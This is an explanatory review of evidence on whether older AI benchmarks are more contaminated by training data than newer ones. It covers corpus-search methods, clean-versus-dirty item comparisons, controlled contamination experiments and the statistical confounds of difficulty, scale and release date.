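# Are older AI benchmarks more contaminated than newer ones? The evidence and what confounds it

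## What contamination is, and why a test's age is hard to interpret

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, with a fixed set of questions, programming tasks or images and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores alongside new models, and researchers use them to rank systems and judge the field's progress. The results have also influenced AI funding and research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987, poor results on the first speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. In 2012, a neural network won on the image benchmark ImageNet by a wide margin, which set off the deep-learning boom.

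A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. Models often score higher on old public benchmarks than on new ones. Contamination can cause this gap, because old items have had years to leak, but the gap can also appear without any leak if the new tests are harder, follow different labelling conventions or draw on different material.

Benchmark items mostly reach training data by accident. A large language model learns by predicting text, much of which comes from automated copies of the public web. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) reports that one open archive, Common Crawl, supplied over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models. Benchmark developers usually post their questions and answers online so that others can run the test. *LLM Benchmark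 Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies then spread to code repositories, forums and derivative datasets. A model developer who removes the original file from the training data may leave these copies in. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the result to two students who both score 92% on an exam, where the score alone doesn't show which one reasoned through every question and which had prior access to the answer key.

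### Exposure and score inflation

Exposure is how much of a benchmark appears in a model's training text, whether or not it changes the model's score. Score inflation is how much higher the model scores because it has seen the test items. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, calls the two "different objects of inference". A researcher with access to the training text can look for exposure directly, but measuring inflation requires knowing what the same model would have scored without the leak, which nobody can observe.

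*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead defines contamination by its effect, as benchmark performance that does not carry over to similar questions. This definition covers inflated scores whatever their cause, including picking models by their benchmark scores. However, it would count a test as uncontaminated if its items appeared throughout the training data without affecting scores.

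Li and colleagues found close matches in Common Crawl for 29% of the items in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and for 12% of those in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Models scored up to 7 points higher on the matched HellaSwag items than on the rest, but the advantage on MMLU was minimal, even though a larger share of its items had matches. These comparisons are shaky because the matched items are not a random sample. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and so are more likely to recur online. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that specialists write hard items in controlled settings and that these items circulate less. A model may therefore do well on matched items simply because they are easy.

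Experimenters can avoid this problem by contaminating the training data themselves. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, mixed benchmark questions and their correct answers into the training text of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Repeating items four times inflated the score by about one percentage point, and repeating them 144 times inflated it by 19 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did the same with whole copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, and models of up to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and reached the ceiling with around 100. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

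These models are tiny beside commercial ones, so the doses will not transfer. The general pattern, that a few copies may have almost no effect, seems more likely to hold. However, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that contamination made little or no difference to a model's maths scores straight after pretraining, but that its effect appeared after fine-tuning.

Singh's own experiment measured the effect of exposure cleanly, using 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task has four candidate values, and a model needs to know an arbitrary private fact to identify the right one. Singh trained two versions of each model, and each version saw the facts for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has a score with exposure and a score without it, so the task's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, which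 is what guessing would produce. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Nobody can retrain a commercial model in this way, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as a test's age.

### What "older" can mean

A test's age is a poor measure of a model's exposure to it, partly because "age" can refer to the date of the source material, the test's release date, whether the test came before or after the model's training cutoff, or how many years it has been in circulation.

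The source date is when the material behind a test first appeared, and the release date is when the test itself came out. The two can be far apart, as with SWE-bench, a recent test made from old software bugs. Angulo and colleagues describe a private genomics benchmark written from published case reports. Nobody leaked the test, but the reports were on the web before it existed, so a model can recall the association being tested. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, searched 55 billion tokens (word-pieces) of web text for fragments of six benchmarks. Matches were rare, and most came from source pages such as the how-to site WikiHow, not from answer keys. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, advises benchmark authors to check whether their source materials are already in common training corpora. An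 old source counts as contamination only if the test item copies it closely, but it can help a model even when the item doesn't.

A benchmark's release date is also hard to interpret without knowing the model's training cutoff, the date after which, by the developer's account, little or no training text was collected. The same benchmark can come out after one model's cutoff and well before another's. Reports gathered for the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) show this pattern. Those about GPT-3, launched in 2020, mostly concern datasets from 2016, while those about GPT-4, launched in 2023, mostly concern datasets from 2018 to 2022.

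A model's training cutoff is also imprecise. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which accuracy dropped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed one drop at February 2023 and another at December 2024. Its training data evidently covered the period between them only partially, so a test released in 2024 would predate the declared cutoff but might barely appear in the training text. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes similar mismatches to the large amount of old text in new web crawls and to developers' frequent failure to remove duplicates.

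Copying and discussion after release also expose some tests more than others, so two tests of the same age can differ greatly in exposure. Li and colleagues compared web archives from 2017–2020 with those from 2020–2023. Exposure rose by only 0.2 percentage points for WinoGrande, whose items people wrote from scratch, and 0.3 points for CommonsenseQA, which was built on a little-known database. For benchmarks drawn from academic exams, as many as 21% of items turned up over the same period. Students and teachers share exam questions, but hardly anyone has a reason to repost a WinoGrande sentence.

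### Splitting the gap in two

Call a model's clean score on a test the score it would have had without ever seeing the items. Its actual score is then the clean score plus the inflation, and subtracting the new test from the old gives:

old score − new score = (inflation on old − inflation on new) + (clean score on old − clean score on new)

A gap of 12 points could mean that the two tests are equally hard and scores on the old one are inflated by 12 points more. It could equally mean that neither test's scores are inflated and the new test is 12 points harder. A gap of zero doesn't rule out inflation on the old test, because the new test may be easier. The equation has no term for exposure because exposure affects the gap only through the inflation it causes.

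A test's difficulty affects its clean scores, the ones models would get without contamination. Benchmark designers often make a new test harder on purpose because models have nearly maxed out the previous one. The choice of questions can also affect difficulty. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the designers discarded many candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then added others without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions. A comparison between an unfiltered old test and a filtered new one would therefore show a score gap on the day the new test was released, even if neither was contaminated.

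Annotation style, meaning the conventions used to write a test's questions, labels and reference answers, can have the same effect. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, than its result on another maths test, MathQA, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format explains the gap. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA, in their setup, required a single token naming the chosen option.

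Distribution shift is a difference between the populations of texts, images or problems from which two tests are drawn. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) repeated the procedure behind SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, with articles from the New York Times. Model scores fell by 3.8 points on average and human scores by 0.1. A test can therefore become harder for models while staying about as hard for people, and asking human volunteers to confirm that two tests are equally difficult would have missed this.

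### A comparison model that could not have seen either test

One way to estimate the clean part of the gap is to give both tests to a second model trained before either test existed. The released items can't have inflated its scores, so any gap between them must come from the tests. Subtracting that gap from the suspected model's gap should leave the difference in inflation between the two tests. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and use it, for example, to study minimum wages by comparing the change in employment in states that raised the wage with the change in states that did not.

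The method relies on an assumption that economists call parallel trends. For tests, this means that moving from the old test to the new one would lower both models' scores by the same amount if neither had seen any items. The invented scores below show how much the result depends on what "the same amount" means.

| | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under suspicion | 84 | 72 | 12 |
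| Comparison model | 50 | 43 | 7 |

The comparison model scores 7 percentage points lower on the new test, and the suspected model scores 12 points lower, which leaves 5 points of the suspected model's drop unexplained.

The alternative is to use odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The comparison model's odds fall from 50:50, or 1, to 43:57, or about 0.75, a drop of roughly a quarter. The suspected model starts at 84:16, or 5.25. If its odds fell by the same factor, they would be about 3.96, a score of about 80. It actually scored 72, so about 8 points of its drop remain unexplained. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, which turns the multiplication into a subtraction (1.66 − 0.28 = 1.38).

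The two answers differ because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near the top of the scale. The same increase in difficulty therefore lowers a score of 84 by fewer points than it lowers a score nearer the middle. For a stronger model, the choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 97 on the old test and 93 on the new one. Its 4-point drop is smaller than the comparison model's 7-point drop, which suggests no extra inflation on the old test. On the log-odds scale, though, its predicted score on the new test is about 96, and its actual score is 3 points lower, which suggests extra inflation.

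*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the econometric methods, warns that trends that are parallel on one scale will generally not be parallel on another. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed that the scale stops mattering in essentially three cases: when treatment is assigned at random, when untreated outcomes stay stable over time, or when the first condition holds for one part of the population and the second for the rest. For two tests, the nearest equivalents are a comparison model as able as the suspected one, or tests that are equally hard to begin with, and neither is common. Log-odds have some theoretical support because they fit a simple picture in which each item has a difficulty, each model has an ability, and only the difference between the two matters. Even that picture is approximate when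 items vary in difficulty. Reporting both figures, 5 and 8, is more honest than choosing one.

Dekoninck and colleagues give both tests to 20 reference models and fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the other. This avoids fixing a scale in advance. But the reference models are recent and may be contaminated too, in which case the method measures only inflation beyond what is usual.

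A truly old comparison model has the opposite problem, because it may be too weak to show any difference. A model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25% however hard the questions are, so it would score about the same on an easy test and a very hard one. Haimes and colleagues compare this to a primary-school pupil who sits two maths papers, one covering all the school years and the other covering the lower years plus university maths. The pupil may score the same on both, even though the papers differ. Scores near 100% are also hard to compare because the model makes so few errors. On the log-odds scale, small differences there count heavily, since a drop from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds. Su and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. This makes tests with different numbers of options comparable, but the scores of a model that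 is guessing remain uninformative.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If each test in the invented example had 500 items and the four scores were independent, the 5-point remainder would have a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone could produce it.

The check works better when the models differ in little except their training data. Su and colleagues used eight 4-billion-parameter models with the same design and training recipe, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If copies of a benchmark had leaked, models trained on pages collected after its release should have assigned higher probabilities to its correct answers. They did not, which is evidence against large score inflation in those models. It is weaker evidence about exposure, because each model was trained on only a small sample of its year's text.

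The same subtraction also works between items within one test. *CleanScore* (2026) trained a model on 100 GSM8K problems and held out another 100. Accuracy on the problems used in training rose from 46% to 61%. Part of that rise could come from general practice with the format, and the change in accuracy on the held-out problems is meant to measure that part.

### What a study would have to hold fixed

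A score gap between an old test and a new one can be attributed to leakage only if the tests match in difficulty, annotation style and source population. Haimes and colleagues wrote a new set of questions to match part of TruthfulQA and checked the match in four ways. Models from before the benchmark's release had to score about the same on both sets. The sets had to show no difference on a statistical measure of similarity in meaning. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance, and so did people asked to pick out the new item among three. The new set passed, and some of the 20 models they then tested scored as much as 16 points lower on it than on the original. However, the check on older models could have missed a real difference in difficulty, because two of the three models had error margins of 7 to 8 points.

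Both tests also have to be scored identically and correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for grading MATH gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. A study that graded its old test with the repaired version and its new test with the faulty one could produce a false gap of tens of points.

The comparison model must predate both tests and their sources, or it may have been trained on the old test's source material but not the new test's. It must score well above chance and well below the ceiling. It also needs the same preparation as the suspected model. Training on the test task, which means practice on similar material but not on the test items themselves, can raise a newer model's clean score on the old format, and that gain can be mistaken for inflation from contamination.

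The dates used have to be those of the text the model learned from, which the declared cutoff gives only roughly. The model also must not have seen the new test's items or their sources, because any inflation in the new test's scores narrows the gap between the two tests and hides an equal amount of inflation on the old one.

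## Searching training text for test items

Searching training text for test items gives the most direct evidence of exposure. Commercial developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers mostly search public collections. A match there shows that any developer could have collected the item, but not that a particular developer kept the page or that any model's score rose because of it.

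The size of these collections used to limit such searches. In earlier systems, an index that could find any exact string took up two to 29 times as much storage as the text. *Infini-gram Mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cut this to 44% of the text's size with a type of compressed index that biologists use on genomes. One machine indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days.

The collections they searched differ in size, date and filtering, which affects the results. The Pile, a training set for open models, holds 1.3 terabytes of text and ends in 2020. DCLM-baseline, another training set, holds 16.7 terabytes of filtered web pages from about ten years of crawling and ends in 2022. The others are unfiltered Common Crawl releases from early 2025, each roughly 8 to 10 terabytes.

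### How the matching works

Xu and colleagues cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at every word. They then look for an exact copy of each string anywhere in the collection. An item's score, written η, is the share of its strings that turn up at least once:

η = strings found ÷ strings searched

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% to below 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. These thresholds come from Meta's Llama 2 report. For most tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the question alone, because an answer may be only a number or a letter. For reading tests, they searched for the passage the questions are about. They used up to 1,000 items from each test.

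The top threshold is strict. Suppose a question has 30 equally long words and 180 characters, which yields 22 strings, and the only copy on the web has one word changed in the middle. Nine of the 22 strings contain that word, so the search misses them and η falls to 59%. The item now counts as suspicious, although any reader would call the page a copy. With two changed words in the right places, η falls to 18% and the item counts as clean. The dirty rate is therefore close to a count of verbatim copies. It can also include items that nobody copied, because the strings don't all have to come from the same page, so an item made of stock phrases can score high.

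### Results by release year

The table shows the percentage of dirty items for nine of the 24 benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level ones. AIME 2024 is the 2024 edition of an American high-school mathematics competition. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that reuses many of its questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from experts.

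| Benchmark | Released | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (passages) | 2016 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2018 | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
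| AIME 2024 | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Older benchmarks have higher dirty rates on average. In DCLM-baseline, the mean is 15.6% for the nine benchmarks from 2016 to 2019, compared with 3.4% for the 15 later ones.

Part of this difference arises because GPQA and AIME 2024 came out after the cutoffs of the Pile and DCLM-baseline, so their rates there had to be zero unless the questions came from older pages. Their rates in the 2025 crawls are more informative, though based on small counts. Four of GPQA's 448 questions were dirty in January 2025 and nine in the next release. One match was a blog post quoting a sample question. For AIME 2024, three of 30 problems were dirty in January and one in the next release. Xu and colleagues traced a match to the website of Art of Problem Solving, which publishes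 the exams.

GSM8K is a better case of a test that started clean, because it was already public before the DCLM-baseline data ends. Its contamination rate there was still only 0.2%, but by January 2025 it had risen to 5.5%, or 7.6% by a more detailed count in the same paper. Most of these matches came from a single dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. That dataset pairs GSM8K questions with deliberately wrong working and final answers, to test whether models can spot the errors. A model trained on it would have seen the questions but not the correct answers.

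Rates also vary widely between crawls. Between two successive releases in early 2025, SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% and ARC-Challenge's fell from 11.9% to 4.0%, though neither test had aged by more than a few weeks. A few pages that each hold a large part of a test could cause such changes. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that matches for HellaSwag cluster on a few websites. A dirty rate from a single crawl is therefore an unreliable measure of how far a test has spread.

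### Origin, subject and collection size

Li and colleagues found similar rates with a different method. They searched Bing for each question together with its correct answer, compared the returned pages with the query using a measure that tolerates small differences in wording, and then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed those pages. They flagged 29.1% of MMLU and 28.7% of ARC-Challenge, compared with the 27.7% and 32.6% that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline. For CommonsenseQA, Li and colleagues flagged 1.6% and Xu and colleagues 1.0%. For WinoGrande, the rates were 1.1% and zero, respectively. This agreement makes it less likely that either method produced the rates as an artefact.

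Release date poorly predicts the contamination rates of these benchmarks. ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA both date from 2018, but one has a rate many times the other's. Li and colleagues found the highest rate, 45.8%, in C-Eval, the newest of their six benchmarks. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions released in May 2023, five months before the end of the period they searched.

Where a benchmark's questions come from predicts exposure much better than its release date does. C-Eval, MMLU and ARC took their questions from existing exams, unlike the hand-written WinoGrande. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024 and would count as new by release date, but 5.9% of its questions already appear in the Pile, which ends in 2020.

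A benchmark's subject is harder to separate from its age. Xu and colleagues note that commonsense and reading tests tend to have higher rates than mathematics and coding tests. But all nine of their commonsense and reading benchmarks date from 2019 or earlier, and all nine of their mathematics and coding benchmarks date from 2021 or later. Their sample contains no old mathematics tests, so it can't show whether those are as exposed as old science tests.

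Only the six knowledge benchmarks, released between 2020 and 2025, allow a comparison of older and newer tests within one subject. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval reuse questions from exams or an earlier benchmark, and their contamination rates in DCLM-baseline are 27.7%, 16.2% and 3.1%. The rates for the other three are 0.1%, zero and zero. The source of the questions fits these rates better than release date does, but six tests are too few to establish which matters more, and both tests with a rate of zero were released after DCLM-baseline's cutoff.

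A test's rate depends as much on the collection searched as on the test itself. ARC-Challenge has a rate of 1.4% in the Pile and 32.6% in DCLM-baseline, a collection 13 times larger. Most tests have lower rates in the January 2025 crawl than in DCLM-baseline, even though the crawl is more recent. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because DCLM-baseline is larger and consists of high-quality pages from a decade of crawls. Two models with the same training cutoff can therefore differ greatly in exposure to the same test if their developers selected different pages.

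Exposure to a given test can still grow with time. MMLU's designers published a list of web addresses for developers to exclude from training data. Li and colleagues found that excluding those addresses would have avoided only 1.5% of the matches they detected, while excluding the entire websites would have avoided 21%. The questions had either spread to other sites or been there all along. HellaSwag's exposure rose by 8.3 percentage points between the 2017–2020 archives and the 2020–2023 archives. The method may exaggerate this growth, since a search engine returns only pages that still exist, and more of the older pages will have disappeared.

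### What exact matching misses and wrongly counts

Exact matching can't detect a reworded question or a translated one, which shares almost no strings with the original. The search by Xu and colleagues is even case-sensitive. Results for HellaSwag vary widely with the method. Xu and colleagues classed none of its items as dirty in DCLM-baseline, but 34% as suspicious. Li and colleagues, who allowed small differences in wording, flagged 12.4%.

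Searching by meaning would catch more copies, but Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tried it in a small pilot and found that it missed too many similar passages. They also point out that a model can answer a factual question only if the fact was somewhere in its training text. A search that flagged every passage stating the fact would count ordinary learning as contamination.

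Test material can also reach a model by routes other than web text. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that it can arrive through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Material from coding tests can also arrive through collections of code. Xu and colleagues found only one of 500 SWE-bench items in each of the 2025 crawls, but the benchmark's source repositories appear in The Stack, a public collection of code for training models.

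Wrong matches matter most for reading tests. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match shows only that the collection contains a Wikipedia paragraph, not that it contains the question SQuAD's annotators wrote about that paragraph. The 40.1% rate for SQuAD, the highest that Xu and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence that the test leaked.

For other tests, text that matches a question may not include the answer. Xu and colleagues gave each dirty item and a matching excerpt to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the match. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own form, and another 2.1% with the answer reworded. The answer was missing for 10.9%, compared with 30.2% in the January 2025 crawl. Between 1% and 3% of the matches in each collection were accidental. For example, the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you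 buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

These shares are rough. SQuAD and another reading test, CoQA, account for more than a quarter of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, and their passages normally contain the answers by design. This could raise the share of matches that come with an answer. But GPT-4o-mini was given only about 850 characters of each page, so it would have missed an answer key further down.

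### Comparing scores on clean and dirty items

Researchers usually estimate the effect of exposure by splitting a test into clean and dirty items and comparing a model's scores on each. Li and colleagues found the largest difference on C-Eval, where the Chinese-English model Yi 6B scored 67.2% on the clean items and 81.2% on those that had appeared online with their answers, a difference of 14 points.

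Some of that difference could arise because the dirty items are easier. Models that probably never saw the Chinese pages provide a check. Li and colleagues treat Mistral 7B as an English-only model, and it scored 1 point lower on the dirty items than on the clean ones. This suggests that the dirty items aren't much easier, and that a good part of Yi's advantage may be inflation from contamination. Llama-2 7B, another English model, scored 2 points higher on the dirty items, but its 31% on the clean ones was too close to guessing to be informative.

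A difference between two parts of a test is not the same as inflation of the whole score. Singh and colleagues use a measure called estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole test minus its score on the clean part. If p is the share of dirty items, this works out as:

estimated performance gain = p × (score on dirty items − score on clean items)

A large difference on a few items therefore adds little to the total score. On HellaSwag, for example, Li and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B had a 7-point advantage on items that had appeared with their answers and a 6.2-point advantage on all dirty items. Only 8.3% of HellaSwag was dirty in the period they searched when evaluating Llama models, so the estimated gain is about half a point. On C-Eval, where nearly half the items were dirty, Yi's estimated gain is roughly 6 points.

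Singh and colleagues applied the measure to 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four were first-generation Llama models from Meta, with up to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models, trained on the Pile, with up to 12 billion. Unlike most such studies, theirs searched the models' own training text.

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the overlap between an item and the training text. The best overall takes the longest continuous stretch of at least eight tokens that the two share and divides its length by the length of the item. Adding up many short matches worked less well, because everyday phrases from unrelated pages can together cover most of an item. For each model and benchmark, they then chose the threshold at which the estimated gain was largest relative to its statistical error.

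For the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the resulting gains were an estimated 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and 18 points on HumanEval (a set of short programming problems). The gains were 10 points or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA (a test of physical common sense). The Pythia models gained only about 2 to 8 points on the benchmarks where they gained anything.

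High overlap did not always come with a gain. On COPA and Social IQa, two commonsense tests, up to about half the items overlapped with the training text, but no model showed a significant gain. On GSM8K, the Llama models gained but the Pythia models did not. Larger Llama models gained more than smaller ones on about half the benchmarks. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and a few others, the smaller models gained more, perhaps because the larger ones already scored too well to gain much.

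There is good reason to doubt that these gains are all inflation. The thresholds are very low: for GSM8K, a question is flagged if a shared stretch covers about 11% of it. One flagged question asks how many wheels are left over after building 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. Its longest match in the training text contains the words "cars and 73 motorcycles", but with a different number of cars. The two larger Llama models answered the question correctly and the two smaller ones didn't, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the match helped. But larger models also answer more questions correctly when there is no match to help them.

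Choosing the threshold by its effect adds to the doubt, because it favours whichever split separates high-scoring items from low-scoring ones. A split between easy and hard items would do this just as well as a split between seen and unseen ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a careless search over measures could select easy items. They also found that ignoring strings that occur only once in the training text weakened the results, which would mean that a single copy matters. That seems at odds with the one-point gain that Bordt and Pawelczyk found from four copies. Larger models than theirs may need fewer copies, but the contrast could also arise if part of Singh and colleagues' estimated gain came from differences in difficulty.

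### Why clean and dirty items may differ in difficulty

Clean and dirty items can also differ in difficulty for reasons other than the tendency of easy items to recur online. A long question contains more strings that could match the training text, and its length may also make it harder. A question about a famous event matches more pages, and a model is more likely to answer it correctly even if the question itself was not in its training text.

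Singh and colleagues collected developers' own estimates of how much contamination raised their models' scores. For GPT-3, the estimated gains range from about +7 to −9.8 points. A negative figure means that the model did better on the clean items than on the test as a whole. Seeing test questions in advance is very unlikely to lower a model's score by ten points, so the clean items were probably easier, or there were too few of them for a reliable score. GPT-3's developers flagged any item that shared a single string of 8 to 13 words with the training data, which left only about a tenth of the items counted as clean on some benchmarks.

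MMLU provides clearer evidence. Li and colleagues separated questions that had appeared online with their answers from those that had appeared without them. All seven base Llama and Llama-2 models scored lower on the questions without answers than on clean questions, by 15 points for the 65-billion-parameter Llama model. Seeing a question without its answer should make little difference or help slightly, so these questions are probably harder. If the two kinds of contaminated question are combined, low scores on the harder ones can hide a real advantage on those that appeared with answers. This may partly explain why MMLU as a whole showed so little effect.

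The HellaSwag results also conflict, so they can't show on their own that exposure raised scores. Llama-2 70B's 7-point advantage is close to the 7.4 points that Meta reported for the same model. But in a second set of results, in an appendix to the paper by Li and colleagues, the model scores 1.5 points lower on the dirty items than on the clean ones. Five of the other six Llama models also score lower on the dirty items there.

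The scoring method can also create a difference. In HellaSwag, a model picks the ending of a short text that it assigns the highest probability. Singh and colleagues suspect that any phrase from the correct ending that also appears in the training text makes that ending more probable, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated page. This would raise the score even if the test item was not in the training text.

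### Adding whole benchmarks to the training data

Controlled experiments avoid these differences in difficulty. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different sets of worked solutions. One set had 15,000 clean examples. Another had 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six science and mathematics benchmarks, for a total of 13,735 examples.

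The model trained on clean examples averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks. The model that had seen the questions averaged 53.3%, even though its training set was slightly smaller. This is strong evidence that exposure can inflate scores. But the added questions were also good practice for the task, and the experiment left no part of the benchmarks unseen, so we can't tell exactly how much of the increase came from recalling the answers.

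The model's exposure to the benchmark questions was also far greater than an accidental leak would normally cause. The questions made up 27% of the fine-tuning examples. With Wang and colleagues' default of five passes over the data, the model would have processed each question 15 times, at the very end of its training.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 1.2 million examples that contained no test questions, and it averaged 61.2%, a larger gain than the leak produced. An outsider who knew only that a model had gone from 42.5% to 53.3% couldn't tell whether it had trained on leaked test questions or on more clean examples.

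The gains did not follow the age of the tests either. Among the benchmarks with published scores for both models, the largest increase was on AIME 2025, one of the newest tests, where accuracy rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. On the 2023 edition of the AMC, another American mathematics competition, the score stayed at 77.5%. All six benchmarks had the same number of copies in the training data, so older tests did not appear more often than newer ones.

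## Comparing different datasets by release date

Comparing scores by release date requires no access to the training text. If leaked material raises scores, a model should do better on datasets released before its developer collected the training text than on later ones. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) was the first systematic study of this pattern.

They tested 12 language models released between 2020 and 2023, all since superseded. Five were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, from the original davinci to GPT-3.5-turbo. The other seven were open models with about 7 billion parameters, including Meta's OPT and LLaMA. Each model took 16 classification tests, which required choosing a label from a short list. Nine of the tests date from 2009 to 2019 and belong to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. The other seven date from 2021 to 2023 and are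 more specialised. In FOMC, for example, the model must judge whether a sentence from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee points to tighter or looser monetary policy, and in NewsMet it must judge whether a headline is metaphorical.

Twelve models and 16 datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 of them, the dataset came out before the model's training text was complete, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

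Li and Flanigan looked for "task contamination", which is broader than leaked test items. It covers any worked examples of a task in the training data, because a model that has seen such examples is no longer doing the task for the first time. This overlaps with training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt do not regard as malpractice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). Even a clear difference between the two groups of pairs would therefore not show that test items had leaked.

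### Beating the majority baseline

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across datasets. The majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, is 50.5% on QNLI, a GLUE test, but 72.8% on CREPE, a 2023 test about questions with false assumptions. Li and Flanigan counted how often models beat this baseline, so that a few datasets with large differences wouldn't dominate the average. They ran each test zero-shot, with only an instruction in the prompt, and few-shot, with some solved examples as well.

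The table gives the counts from their published scores, with ties treated as failures.

| Datasets | Pairs | Zero-shot wins | Few-shot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2019, released before collection | 108 | 60 (56%) | 74 (69%) |
| 2021–2022, released before collection | 28 | 7 (25%) | 17 (61%) |
| 2021–2023, released after collection | 56 | 7 (13%) | 12 (21%) |

Across the first two rows combined, models beat the baseline zero-shot in 49% of the pairs where they could have seen the dataset and 13% of the pairs where they should not have been able to. With solved examples, the figures are 67% and 21%.

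Some wins could be due to chance. On WNLI, which has 71 items, one GPT-3 version beat the baseline by 10 points, or only seven items. On QNLI, which has 5,463 items, a lead of 7 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Li and Flanigan therefore also counted only the wins that passed a t-test at the 99% level, and the difference between earlier and later datasets remained. They compared the two groups of pairs with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The difference was significant at the 99% level in both settings.

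In 51 of their model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out after the model's training data was collected, and the model could not produce examples of the task on request. Only one of these pairs showed a significant win in either setting.

Li and Flanigan argue that whether a dataset was released before or after a model's training data was collected matters more than its absolute date, because the pattern appears in models with different collection dates. The zero-shot scores only partly support this. All the datasets in the table's first two rows were available before collection, but models beat the baseline on 56% of the older ones and only 25% of the newer ones. Something other than availability made the newer datasets harder to do from an instruction alone.

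The model's ability also affects the results. The three latest GPT-3 versions account for all seven zero-shot wins in the middle row, out of nine chances, while the open models had no wins in 19 chances. A given dataset is more likely to have been available for training a later model, but later models are often better too. A difference-in-differences check could help separate the two effects, but none of the 12 models predates the older datasets.

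### Evidence from the models and their training data

Li and Flanigan also prompted each model to generate training examples for each task. The GPT-3 version davinci-001 did so for three of the 16 datasets, davinci-002 for seven, and davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo for 13. Zero-shot performance rose over the same versions.

However, the examples did not have to match any real item. One prompt asked for sentiment-analysis examples labelled positive or negative, which a model can write if it knows what sentiment analysis is. Models that are better at following such a request are probably also better at the task. This method couldn't test models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

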